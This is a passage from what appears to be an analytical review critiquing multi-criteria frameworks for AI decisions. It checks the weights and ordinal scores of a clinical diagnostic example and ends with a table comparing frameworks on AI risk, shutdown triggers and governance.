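2 + 2a > 4 − a, or a > 2/3.

The researchers report this threshold as about 0.67 and add that it assumes equal weights for privacy and fairness. That assumption is unnecessary because each system scores the same on privacy as on fairness, so only the combined weight of the two criteria affects this decision.

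The weights vary with the clinical setting. System B scores higher in routine outpatient care, paediatrics, geriatric care and community health. System A scores higher only in the emergency department, where an accuracy weight of 0.7 gives it 3.4 to B's 3.3. The researchers consider B's lead in outpatient care robust because B still scores higher there when accuracy has a weight of 0.6.

That conclusion depends on the scores as well as the weights. The researchers describe their scoring as ordinal, so a score of 3 for B's accuracy means only that B is less accurate than A. If B scored 2 instead, the order on every criterion would be the same, but the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. At a weight of 0.6, A would then win by 3.2 to 2.8. Testing many weights with one set of ordinal scores can therefore make a result seem more robust than it is.

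Fairness also overlaps with accuracy. A system is fair if it performs equally well for different groups, so better diagnoses for a poorly served group raise the fairness score. They can also raise average accuracy, so the same improvement can count twice.

To prevent some trade-offs, the framework would exclude any system that falls below a minimum on privacy or justice before adding up scores. It classes both as intrinsic values, which people should respect for their own sake, and requires every intrinsic value to have a weight above zero. The weight requirement has little effect, since a weight of 0.001 satisfies it. A minimum could decide the outcome, but the example doesn't set one. If privacy had to score at least 3, System A would be excluded everywhere, including the emergency department, where it wins.

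Like Olabanjo and Honenberger's larger comparison of diagnostic tools, this one uses made-up scores, and its weights did not come from real patients or doctors. The researchers acknowledge both. They intend the framework to cover an AI system's whole life, up to its decommissioning, but the example has no row for using neither system, which a hospital would need when deciding whether to switch a system off.

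### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Outcomes or options | Criteria | Weights | Overlap | Who scored | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | A mixture: a halt that works, and three courses with their likely failures | Loss of control, misuse, war, bad lock-in | None, because the halt dominates | Some harms share causes | The two authors | Merged with severity in each rating |
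| SammyDMartin and colleagues | Options | Extinction and extreme suffering, then lock-in, then moral progress | None, but an order of priority | Two criteria concern lock-in | The three authors | None; verdicts depend on timelines and alignment |
| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | Outcomes | Mainly the average person's quality of life, with some concern for animals and AI | None | Categories overlap in value | One author, by preference | None; some endgames called extremely unlikely |
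| O'Brien and colleagues | Options | Danger from the model, harm to users, cost to the developer | None | Harm from a shutdown could count as lost safety or lost benefit | Nobody; the responses have no scores | Triggers set in advance, without figures |
| *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* | Options with results treated as known | Accuracy, privacy, fairness | Invented for each setting; the verdict changes when accuracy has 2/3 | Fairness partly measures accuracy for each group | The researchers, hypothetically | None |
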